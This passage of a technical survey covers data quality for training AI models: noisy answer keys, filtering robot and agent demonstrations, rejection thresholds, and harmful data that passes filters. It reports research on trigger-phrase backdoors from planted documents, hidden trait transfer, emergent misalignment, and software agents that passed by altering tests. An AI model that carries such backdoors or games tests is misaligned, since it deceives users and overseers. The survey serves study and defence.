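| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered the score of three of the four models, probably because they let in wrong answers as well as right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on MATH-500 in which a rule-based verifier accepted 89.6% of right answers and no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language-model verifier checked every appeal and made mistakes at those rates, A would rise to 98.3%, but F would rise to 33.6% and J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65.

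The method in the last column instead uses the appeals to estimate how many right answers the rules reject, then applies forward correction with that estimate. It gave the best average for all four models. An appeal can overturn a wrong answer key only if the second checker works out the answer independently, because a checker that compares answers with the same key will usually repeat the key's mistake.

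### Relabelling during training

Yang and colleagues replace suspect labels with the policy's own most common answer. After the first few passes through the data, their program replaces a label if the share of the policy's answers that agree with the most common one has been rising and that answer has also been the most common one over the training so far.

When half of the labels were wrong, relabelling raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. More than 90% of the replacement answers were correct in the run with active labels. At 90% wrong labels, the gains were only 1.2 and 3.4 points, and the model with active labels barely scored above its untrained level.

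Relabelling works only if right answers become common before the policy learns the wrong labels. An answer's rising share of the policy's outputs is weak evidence that it is correct while the problem's label is still used for training, because training also makes a wrong answer more common if it matches the label. If that wrong answer becomes the policy's usual one, the program won't change the label. And if the policy is confidently wrong about a problem with a correct label, relabelling could replace the right answer with the policy's mistake.

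Agreement among sampled answers is also less informative when it is moderate. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately common answers could be right or wrong, and they caused many of the false rewards when a policy trained on its own majority votes.

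### Dropping problems whose answers all score alike

Some versions of GRPO discard any problem on which every answer in the group gets the same reward. The policy would learn nothing from those answers because none has an advantage over the others, and discarding the problem frees computing time for others. This removes inactive wrong labels, along with correctly labelled problems that the policy always solves or never solves.

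Dropping groups in which every answer gets the same score does not remove active wrong labels, because answers that match the wrong label score 1 and the rest score 0. It can even increase the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose 800 of 1,000 problems have correct labels and 200 have wrong ones. The policy gets mixed scores on 300 of the correctly labeled problems and 100 of the wrongly labeled ones. Dropping the uniform groups leaves 400 problems, and the share with wrong labels rises from 20% to 25%.

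The method therefore assumes that a problem with mixed scores has a trustworthy label. Zhu and Kang tested two algorithms that drop groups with uniform scores, using training data in which half of the answer keys were wrong. Neither consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and both scored at least 3 points lower than a model trained on correct keys.

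## Rejecting poor actions in training and in use

Reinforcement learning requires a policy to make mistakes, and a robot that learns this way can break things. Developers therefore often start by training the policy to imitate recorded actions. A person might steer a robot arm through a task a hundred times. Each moment of each recording becomes a training example, with the robot's sensor readings as the input and the person's next action as the label. Software agents, which are language models that open files, edit code and run tests, can learn from other agents' records in the same way.

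### How small errors compound

A policy's action affects what it encounters next, so one error can lead to others, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph is no more likely to mislabel the next. If a robot arm reaches too far to the left, its camera shows a view unlike any in the demonstrations. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it into even less familiar positions.

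Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it takes one wrong action on average. If it never recovers, every action from the first mistake onwards is wrong, and the average is 37.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, prove a limit on how far a policy can drift. Let H be the number of steps in the task, and dₜ the difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's choice of action at step t, counting from 0. The gap between the situations the policy meets and those the demonstrator met is at most

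(1/H) × Σ (H − t) × dₜ

where KL divergence measures both the gap and dₜ. In a task of 150 steps, a difference at the first step has a weight of 150 and a difference at the last step has a weight of 1. The sum covers the situations that the policy itself reaches, whereas ordinary training reduces the differences only in situations that the demonstrator reached.

A clumsy demonstration can therefore be worth keeping. If a person knocks a cup, stops and realigns the gripper, the recording shows what to do when the gripper is in the wrong place, which a flawless demonstration doesn't show.

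Belkhale and colleagues' experiments support this indirectly. The researchers had a program demonstrate two simulated tasks, one of them fitting a square nut onto a peg, and added random noise in two ways. In one version, the noise pushed the robot off course and the program responded correctly. This generally made the trained policy more reliable, until the demonstrations were spread too thinly over different situations. In the other version, the noise altered the program's own actions, so the demonstrations included wrong moves. With few demonstrations, this did much more harm than a comparable amount of outside disturbance. The researchers didn't test human fumbles, but the results suggest that a policy benefits from imitating the response to trouble but not the mistake.

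*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Policies trained on very smooth, program-generated demonstrations completed none of a set of simulated robot tasks. Adding noise to the demonstrations raised the success rate to 81%, and removing frames in which the robot was idle raised it to 89%. A final filter, based on the starting model's loss, removed 10 of the 120 demonstrations and raised the rate to 95%.

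Clumsy demonstrations still make policies worse. Belkhale and colleagues compared sets of 100 demonstrations of the nut task by people of different skill. Policies trained on the better set succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 12% for the middling set and 2% for the worse set. The worse demonstrations took almost twice as many steps as the better ones, and the people giving them gripped the nut in many different places.

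### Choosing which actions to imitate

The simplest filter keeps only the episodes (complete attempts at a task) that succeeded. This biases the data towards easy cases, as filtering a model's written answers does. *DreamVLA* (2026), which trains humanoid robots this way, points out that the successes may also contain little corrective behaviour.

A finer method judges each action by its advantage, which here means the return expected after that action minus the return expected from the situation in general:

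A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) describes three ways to use the advantage. The first is to keep only actions with a positive advantage. The second is to keep every action and multiply its loss by e^(A/β), where A is the advantage and a smaller β favours the best actions more strongly. With β at 0.5, an action with an advantage of +0.5 gets a weight of 2.72 and one with −0.5 gets 0.37. The third, called conditioning, is to give the policy the advantage as an extra input during training, then set that input to a high value when the policy is in use.

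Experiments so far favour keeping the weaker actions in some form. In *AWLS* (2026), weighting the actions raised a policy's average score on four hand-manipulation tasks from 54.0 to 62.2. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations helped less, and shuffling the weights among the actions removed the benefit. In *STEAM* (2026), a robot that imitated every action folded a towel correctly in 33.3% of attempts. Weighting raised this to 73.3%, and conditioning on a label of "good" or "not good" added another 19 points. All these methods need a second model to estimate the advantages, and its errors carry over to the policy.

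Other methods score each demonstration by its effect on the finished policy. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) runs the trained policy 25 times on a real robot and records which attempts succeed. It then uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those attempts. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it made those in failed attempts more likely.

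*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method called Demo-SCORE. It trains a small classifier to tell the robot's positions in successful attempts from those in failed ones, then discards demonstrations that look like failures. All the demonstrations had succeeded, but some used techniques the robot couldn't copy reliably, such as gripping a pen by the edge of its cap. *RoboDrop* (2026) instead checks whether a demonstration would change the model in the same direction as clean examples do.

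| Method | Task | Success with all demonstrations | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Pulling a book from a shelf | 44% | 84% |
| CUPID | Tucking away a recycling bin | 0% | 84–88% |
| Demo-SCORE | Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Demo-SCORE | Filling a cup with jellybeans | 0% | 20% |
| RoboDrop | Average of four real tasks | 35% | 63.75% |

On the simulated nut task, adding the robot's own successful attempts to the demonstrations gave a success rate of 88.2%, and conditioning on success gave 87.1%. Both methods helped less than Demo-SCORE because they left the unreliable demonstrations in the training data.

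The gains on real robots are large but imprecise. CUPID's 84% is 21 successes in 25 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. In the bin task, two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one-third lifted it. When the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked, the policy slid it every time. CUPID could trace these failures to the sliding demonstrations only because the robot had already failed under the new conditions. Methods that selected consistent demonstrations kept the sliding ones, because those motions varied less.

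Removing demonstrations doesn't always help. On a simulated version of the nut task with several demonstrators, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on an easier lifting task 15% of the data was enough. Chen and colleagues warn that their filter narrows the range of situations a policy learns to handle, so they recommend using it only in the final stage of training.

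Correcting a training example can work better than removing it when only part of it is wrong. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for recordings whose written instruction didn't match the movement. Removing them raised a robot's success rate from 73.8% to 78.8%, but correcting the instructions raised it to 90.0%. The movements were good training data, and the robot needed them to learn precise placement.

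### Masking single steps in software agents' records

A software agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, so the record of one run can contain many sensible actions and a few bad ones. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 records by hand and judged that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, even in failed runs. Discarding a failed run therefore discards mostly good steps.

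Their alternative is to mask the bad steps. A masked step stays in the text that the model reads, but training doesn't count the model's loss on it. The model learns what to do after the mistake without learning to make it. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet mark harmful steps, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the records, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training records | Tasks solved |
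|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The 5,000 successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% |
| All 10,000, harmful steps masked in every run | 29.4% |

Masking scored only 1.3 points higher than keeping only successful runs. Two models trained with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points on average, and the masked dataset was twice as large. The comparison on failed runs alone is more convincing because the researchers repeated the training, and models scored 28.5% without masking and 29.7% with it. The model thus learned most of what it did from successful runs by training on failed ones.

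Claude caught only 28% of the harmful steps among 444 that the researchers had labelled themselves, and 60% of its flags were correct. Successful runs contain fewer harmful steps, so a larger share of the flags there are probably false alarms. This could explain why also masking the flagged steps in successful runs lowered the score.

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masks a step only if the agent's tools return an error message, which is firmer evidence than another model's opinion. It leaves test failures unmasked because an agent often has to make a test fail to reproduce a bug. Masking raised the share of tasks solved from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model, even though most of the runs were successful.

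Their other results show that success is an unreliable label for a whole run. Some agents had passed by altering the tests, and removing about 500 such low-quality successes raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding 4,000 runs that found the right file but failed to fix it raised the score to 42.2%. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 155,144 successful runs by their structure, giving lower scores to runs with habits such as reading the same file repeatedly. Agents trained on the top-ranked runs did better than those trained on random or bottom-ranked ones.

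Which model produced a run can matter more than whether the run succeeded. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved 16.1% of tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Training on successful DeepSeek runs gave 20.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained less from the DeepSeek failures (3.5%) than from Claude's successes (5.6%), so smaller models may be less able to pick out the useful parts of failed runs.

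### Selecting by outcome can reward luck

An episode can also end well because a bad decision happened to pay off. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 2 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average is 0.4, so a good policy never takes it. If a dataset contains 500 episodes of each, about 100 gambles pay 2, and filtering by payoff has these effects:

| Episodes kept | Safe actions | Gambles | Average payoff of a policy that imitates them |
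|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.70 |
| Best 600 | 500 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Best 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |

A mild filter improves the policy, but the strictest one trains it to gamble every time. The strictest filter keeps only episodes with a reward of 2, so the filtered data contains none of the 400 gambles that had a reward of 0.

Weighting episodes by their payoff has the same weakness. If each episode gets a weight of e^(payoff/β), the imitating policy gambles 46% of the time with β at 1 and 61% with β at 0.5. Conditioning on payoff fails too, because a policy conditioned on a payoff of 2 always gambles. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies this flaw in several popular methods. It proposes grouping episodes and conditioning on each group's average payoff, though the grouping may fail where a model can't learn to predict the environment well.

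The advantage compares averages, so it avoids the problem if it is estimated accurately. The 1,000 episodes average 0.7, so the safe action's advantage is +0.3 and the gamble's is −0.3. Estimating those averages takes repeated attempts, because a single gamble beats the safe action 20% of the time, while the average of five gambles does so about 6% of the time.

When an attempt can only succeed or fail, keeping only the successes favours reliable actions, provided the data reflects every attempt. If a careful grip works 90% of the time and a risky one 20%, 100 attempts with each produce 90 careful successes and 20 risky ones. But if someone records demonstrations until there are 100 successes with each grip, the two look equally good. Demo-SCORE recovers the missing information about reliability by having the robot try both.

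### Chow's rule

Even a well-trained policy will sometimes propose a poor action, so a developer can add a rejection step that runs before the action takes effect. If the policy isn't confident enough, it abstains and refers the case to a person.

How confident it should be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right. Suppose a wrong action costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a referral costs c. Acting then has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the policy should act when

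1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c

If the penalty for a referral is 0.1, the policy should act only when its confidence is at least 90%. At exactly 90%, acting and referring have the same expected penalty. This is Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers, comparing the highest probability with 1 − c, where c is the referral penalty. With two answers, c must be below 0.5, because the average penalty for a random guess is only 0.5.

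If the penalty for a wrong action is 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 99%. If that penalty stays at 1 but the reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the total expected penalty for a referral is 0.15 and the threshold falls to 85%.

Instead of handing a task to a person, a system can start over. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) uses a monitor that stops a software agent's run when it predicts failure and starts a new one. If computing time didn't matter, stopping would make sense whenever the current run was less likely to succeed than a new attempt at the same task. A low chance of success alone doesn't justify stopping, because on a hard task a new attempt may be just as unlikely to succeed. Another method tested in the paper slightly reduced the number of tasks solved, probably because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

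### Errors against the share of cases decided

A developer can see what referral achieves by plotting the error rate against the share of cases the policy decides. Suppose 1,000 cases fall into four groups, in which the policy is 99%, 95%, 80% and 60% confident, and these figures match how often it is right. The groups contain 500, 200, 200 and 100 cases. The total cost counts 1 for each error and 0.1 for each referral:

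| Lowest confidence at which the policy acts | Share decided | Errors | Error rate among decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 55 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 45 |
| 80% | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | 65 |
| 60% | 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 95 |

The total penalty for errors and referrals is lowest when the policy decides 70% of cases, the share given by Chow's rule. Deciding the next 200 cases would add 40 errors, or 0.2 per case, while referring a case counts as only 0.1 of an error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the general relationship, which Chow published in 1970. At any point on the curve of errors against rejections, the size of the slope equals the rejection threshold, the chance of error above which the policy refers a case.

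Drawing the curve requires only that the policy rank its cases and that someone check the answers, but choosing a point on it with a fixed 90% confidence threshold requires calibrated confidence scores. If the policy gave 95% confidence to the cases it gets right 80% of the time, it would decide those cases too, and the cost would rise from 45 to 65. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying Chow's rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data. A developer can instead choose the threshold with the lowest cost on held-out cases with known answers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls, so the probabilities needn't be exact everywhere.

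A policy can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident on one kind of case. Suppose the 200 cases at 95% confidence are 160 daytime photographs and 40 night photographs. The policy is right on 99% of the daytime photographs and 79% of the night ones. Its average accuracy is still 95%, so it decides all 200. But about eight of its ten errors are on night photographs, which Chow's rule would refer if the policy's confidence matched its true accuracy on them.

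### When referral fails

A threshold chosen under one set of conditions can be wrong under another. If conditions change and the policy is right in only 75% of the cases where its confidence is 95%, errors among those 200 cases rise from 10 to 50. The policy refers no more cases than before, because its confidence has not changed. The recycling bin's new weight distribution was a change of this kind. It was imperceptible, so it would not have lowered a confidence score based on the camera image before the robot touched the bin.

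Reviewers can also be overloaded. The calculation for the policy in the table assumed that they get all 300 referred cases right. If rushing makes them get 15% wrong, each referral costs 0.25 and the total cost rises from 45 to 90. Chow's rule would then lower the threshold to 75%, leaving 100 referrals and a total cost of 80. If the smaller workload restored the reviewers' accuracy, the total would fall to 65. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets a maximum share of referrals in advance and minimises the cost within that limit.

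Even when the overall referral rate is acceptable, a policy may refer some groups more often than others. Suppose the 1,000 cases include 100 from a group that was rare in the training data. If the policy refers 75 of those (75%) and 225 of the other 900 (25%), the overall rate is 30%, but members of the smaller group have to wait for a person three times as often. Forcing the rates to be equal would make the policy act on cases from that group where its confidence is lower. Training on more examples from the group could reduce both delays and errors, but a filter that misclassifies unusual examples as bad would already have removed some of them.

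### What the policy doesn't learn

Rejecting an action in use protects only the current case, because the policy is unchanged and will propose the same action next time. Masking in training stops the policy from copying a mistake in the records, but it doesn't discourage mistakes that the policy already tends to make.

*SWE-Master* (2026) reports what may be an example from reinforcement learning. The researchers masked runs that hit a limit on time or length, which an earlier project had found helpful. Rewards declined steadily until training collapsed. The researchers attribute this to differences in the starting model and the data, but masking also removes the penalty for running out of time.

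A policy needs an example of a better action to learn it. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a teacher model that scores each step of an agent operating a device and takes over when the agent goes wrong. The record then contains the mistake, the reason it was wrong and the recovery. *FC-SWE* (2026) instead shows a software agent its own failed attempt and the test results before it tries again. Agents trained this way solved 19.0% of the tasks they had failed the first time, compared with 12.6% for agents trained to retry without seeing the failure.

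Referrals can also supply corrections if the developer trains the policy on the reviewers' decisions, but those decisions cover only the cases the policy was unsure about. In the table, the policy decides 700 cases at the best threshold and gets 15 wrong, and no reviewer sees those errors. Sending reviewers a random tenth of the confident cases would add 70 reviews and uncover one or two of these errors in every 1,000 cases. Errors would emerge slowly, but one that recurs on night photographs would eventually stand out.

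## Harmful data that passes quality checks

Most filters check examples for faults such as a wrong label, clumsy writing or an answer that fails a test. Some harmful examples have none of these faults. The harm may come from what a model infers from thousands of examples together, or it may appear only when a prompt contains a phrase that users rarely type. A filter that scores one document at a time for fluency, usefulness or correctness doesn't measure either kind of harm. If harmful examples score as well as harmless ones, filtering shrinks the dataset without making it safer. Planted documents may pass more often than ordinary ones, because their writer can imitate the style that quality classifiers score highly.

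### A near-constant number of planted documents

Attackers often plant documents to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The model behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

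The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They chose a narrow target behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger, because they could measure it without further training.

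The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The extra clean text didn't help, probably because it never contained the trigger. Correctly labelled tigers outweigh a few mislabelled ones because both affect how the model labels tigers, but ordinary documents contain no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

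The number of planted examples also mattered most in the researchers' other experiments. In one, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference there.

A filter therefore has to be judged by how many planted documents it leaves, not by what share of the dataset they form. If the raw data contained 1,000 planted documents, a filter would have to catch 75% to leave 250 and 90% to leave 100. But 250 is not a universal threshold. The largest model in this study had 13 billion parameters, and more complex behaviour may take more examples. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the German experiment,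 further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
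2. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". A stricter content filter is hard to imagine, since nothing but numbers gets through.

The effect depends heavily on the two models having the same starting point. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that in Cloud and colleagues' work a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers. The student named tigers 2.6% of the time, down from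 8.4% before training.

According to that paper, the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce the shift. A student with the same original parameters can match the teacher's numbers by shifting the same way, which also changes its answers about animals. In a different model, the same numbers need not correspond to the same shift. Other researchers explain the effect through individual tokens, and the cause is still unsettled.

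Nief and colleagues considered subliminal learning fragile. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, but in only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt, the standing instruction it had seen during training. The effect also vanished when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on of limited rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and concluded that the transfer was an artefact of LoRA.

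*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) disputes that conclusion. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student named cats 87% of the time with a rank-1 add-on and 3% with full fine-tuning. The 87% is close to a worst case because it comes from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did more unique examples. Some transfer occurred between different base models, though it was weak. Small add-ons and large datasets are ordinary choices, so a developer could create the conditions for strong transfer by accident.

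Traits more serious than a favourite animal can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. A third student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

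The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text it generates. Those two results therefore apply mainly to developers who train one model directly on another's probabilities, and less to those who train on its answers collected from the web.

Some data that looks unrelated to a trait contains readable clues to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe an example called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests. Rules and a language-model judge remove answers that hint at the preference, yet student models trained on the rest still acquire it, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later work found subtle traces in the remaining answers that people and language models could often identify, so a better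 filter might catch them.

A selection step can also create the problem. In logit-linear selection, the developer starts with an existing set of human preferences and keeps only the pairs whose preferred answer becomes relatively more likely when a model receives a biased instruction. Each pair may be sound, but a student model trained on the selection can acquire the bias.

### Narrow flaws with broad effects

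Code with a security hole can still run and pass tests of its intended function. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

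How often the effect appeared depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% for eight questions that the original researchers selected for their interesting results, and 6% for 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In the original tests, neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A checker that examined only the code would therefore treat the two insecure-code datasets alike, although they had different effects. One interpretation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and then acts like that assistant elsewhere.

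Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested. The results are compatible because those models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters.

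Whether data causes misalignment also depends on its form. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the misbehaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had derived from these stories reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the original human-written documents did not. Removing novels about villains from the training data would therefore be a poor first response.

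Adding good data seemed to be an easy remedy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's alignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and found that the models did look almost normal on the usual questions. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code it had trained on:

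| Model | Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The same problem remained when training on the insecure code was followed by training on up to 10,000 good conversations. It also appeared in a model trained on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. That model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. Even the educational examples affected GPT-4.1 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. These models apparently learned from the good data when to behave well, but kept the bad behaviour.

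Other remedies change the training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. But one of the early-stopped models behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared five defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They got the best overall results by mixing general examples into the training data, choosing those that an aligned and a misaligned model differed most in how well they predicted. Mixing in good data can hide misalignment, so this defence also needs testing with prompts that resemble the flawed examples.

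### Removing a topic before training

Filtering works better when the harm lies in what a document says. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon, using harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Documents were flagged if they contained at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the strict filter probably discarded a good deal of harmless science.

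The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on one form of the weapons-related questions. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. This matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could run more steps at little cost, but suitable text may be expensive to collect.

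The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A later training step designed to disrupt the model's processing of dangerous text reduced this ability, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Toxic text is a different case, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4's web text and added toxic posts from 4chan until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100:

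| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic but ended up less toxic with every correction. Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else. Strong steering made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is the fairer comparison because it left the two models about equal at that task, and the toxicity gap was still 20 points. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the data. The best share could be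 quite different for a much larger model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest how both findings could be true. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude, and it may need to recognise rudeness to avoid it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits other experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A developer could therefore reasonably remove instructions for making a weapon but keep some abusive posts, provided that later training teaches the model not to be abusive.

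### Records of origin and tests of the trained model

A record of origin shows where an example came from, who or what wrote it and how it reached the dataset. Number sequences look much the same whichever model wrote them, but a developer could use the record to find out whether the teacher and the student share a base model. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning they usually do, because a model trains on its own answers or those of a closely related model. Even answers that have been checked for correctness could pass on an unwanted trait.

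Records of where data came from would let a developer limit planted documents by capping how many documents come from one source, or by removing everything from a source after finding one bad document. These records are weaker evidence when outsiders can edit a trusted site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Records also fail if someone reposts a model's output as their own writing. For selected preference pairs, records would have to state who chose the pairs and how, since the origin of each pair is genuine.

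Testing the trained model can reveal harm that no single training example shows, but the results depend on the questions asked. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers such as short stories. In the mixed-data experiment, a good prompt made the harm much easier to detect. If GPT-4o gives misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, a tester who reads 100 answers has a 67% chance of seeing none. With the code-like prompt, the rate is 22.3%, and a tester who reads only 20 answers has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. The tester would need to know that the training data contained code to think of that prompt, so inspecting examples is still useful even when each one looks acceptable.

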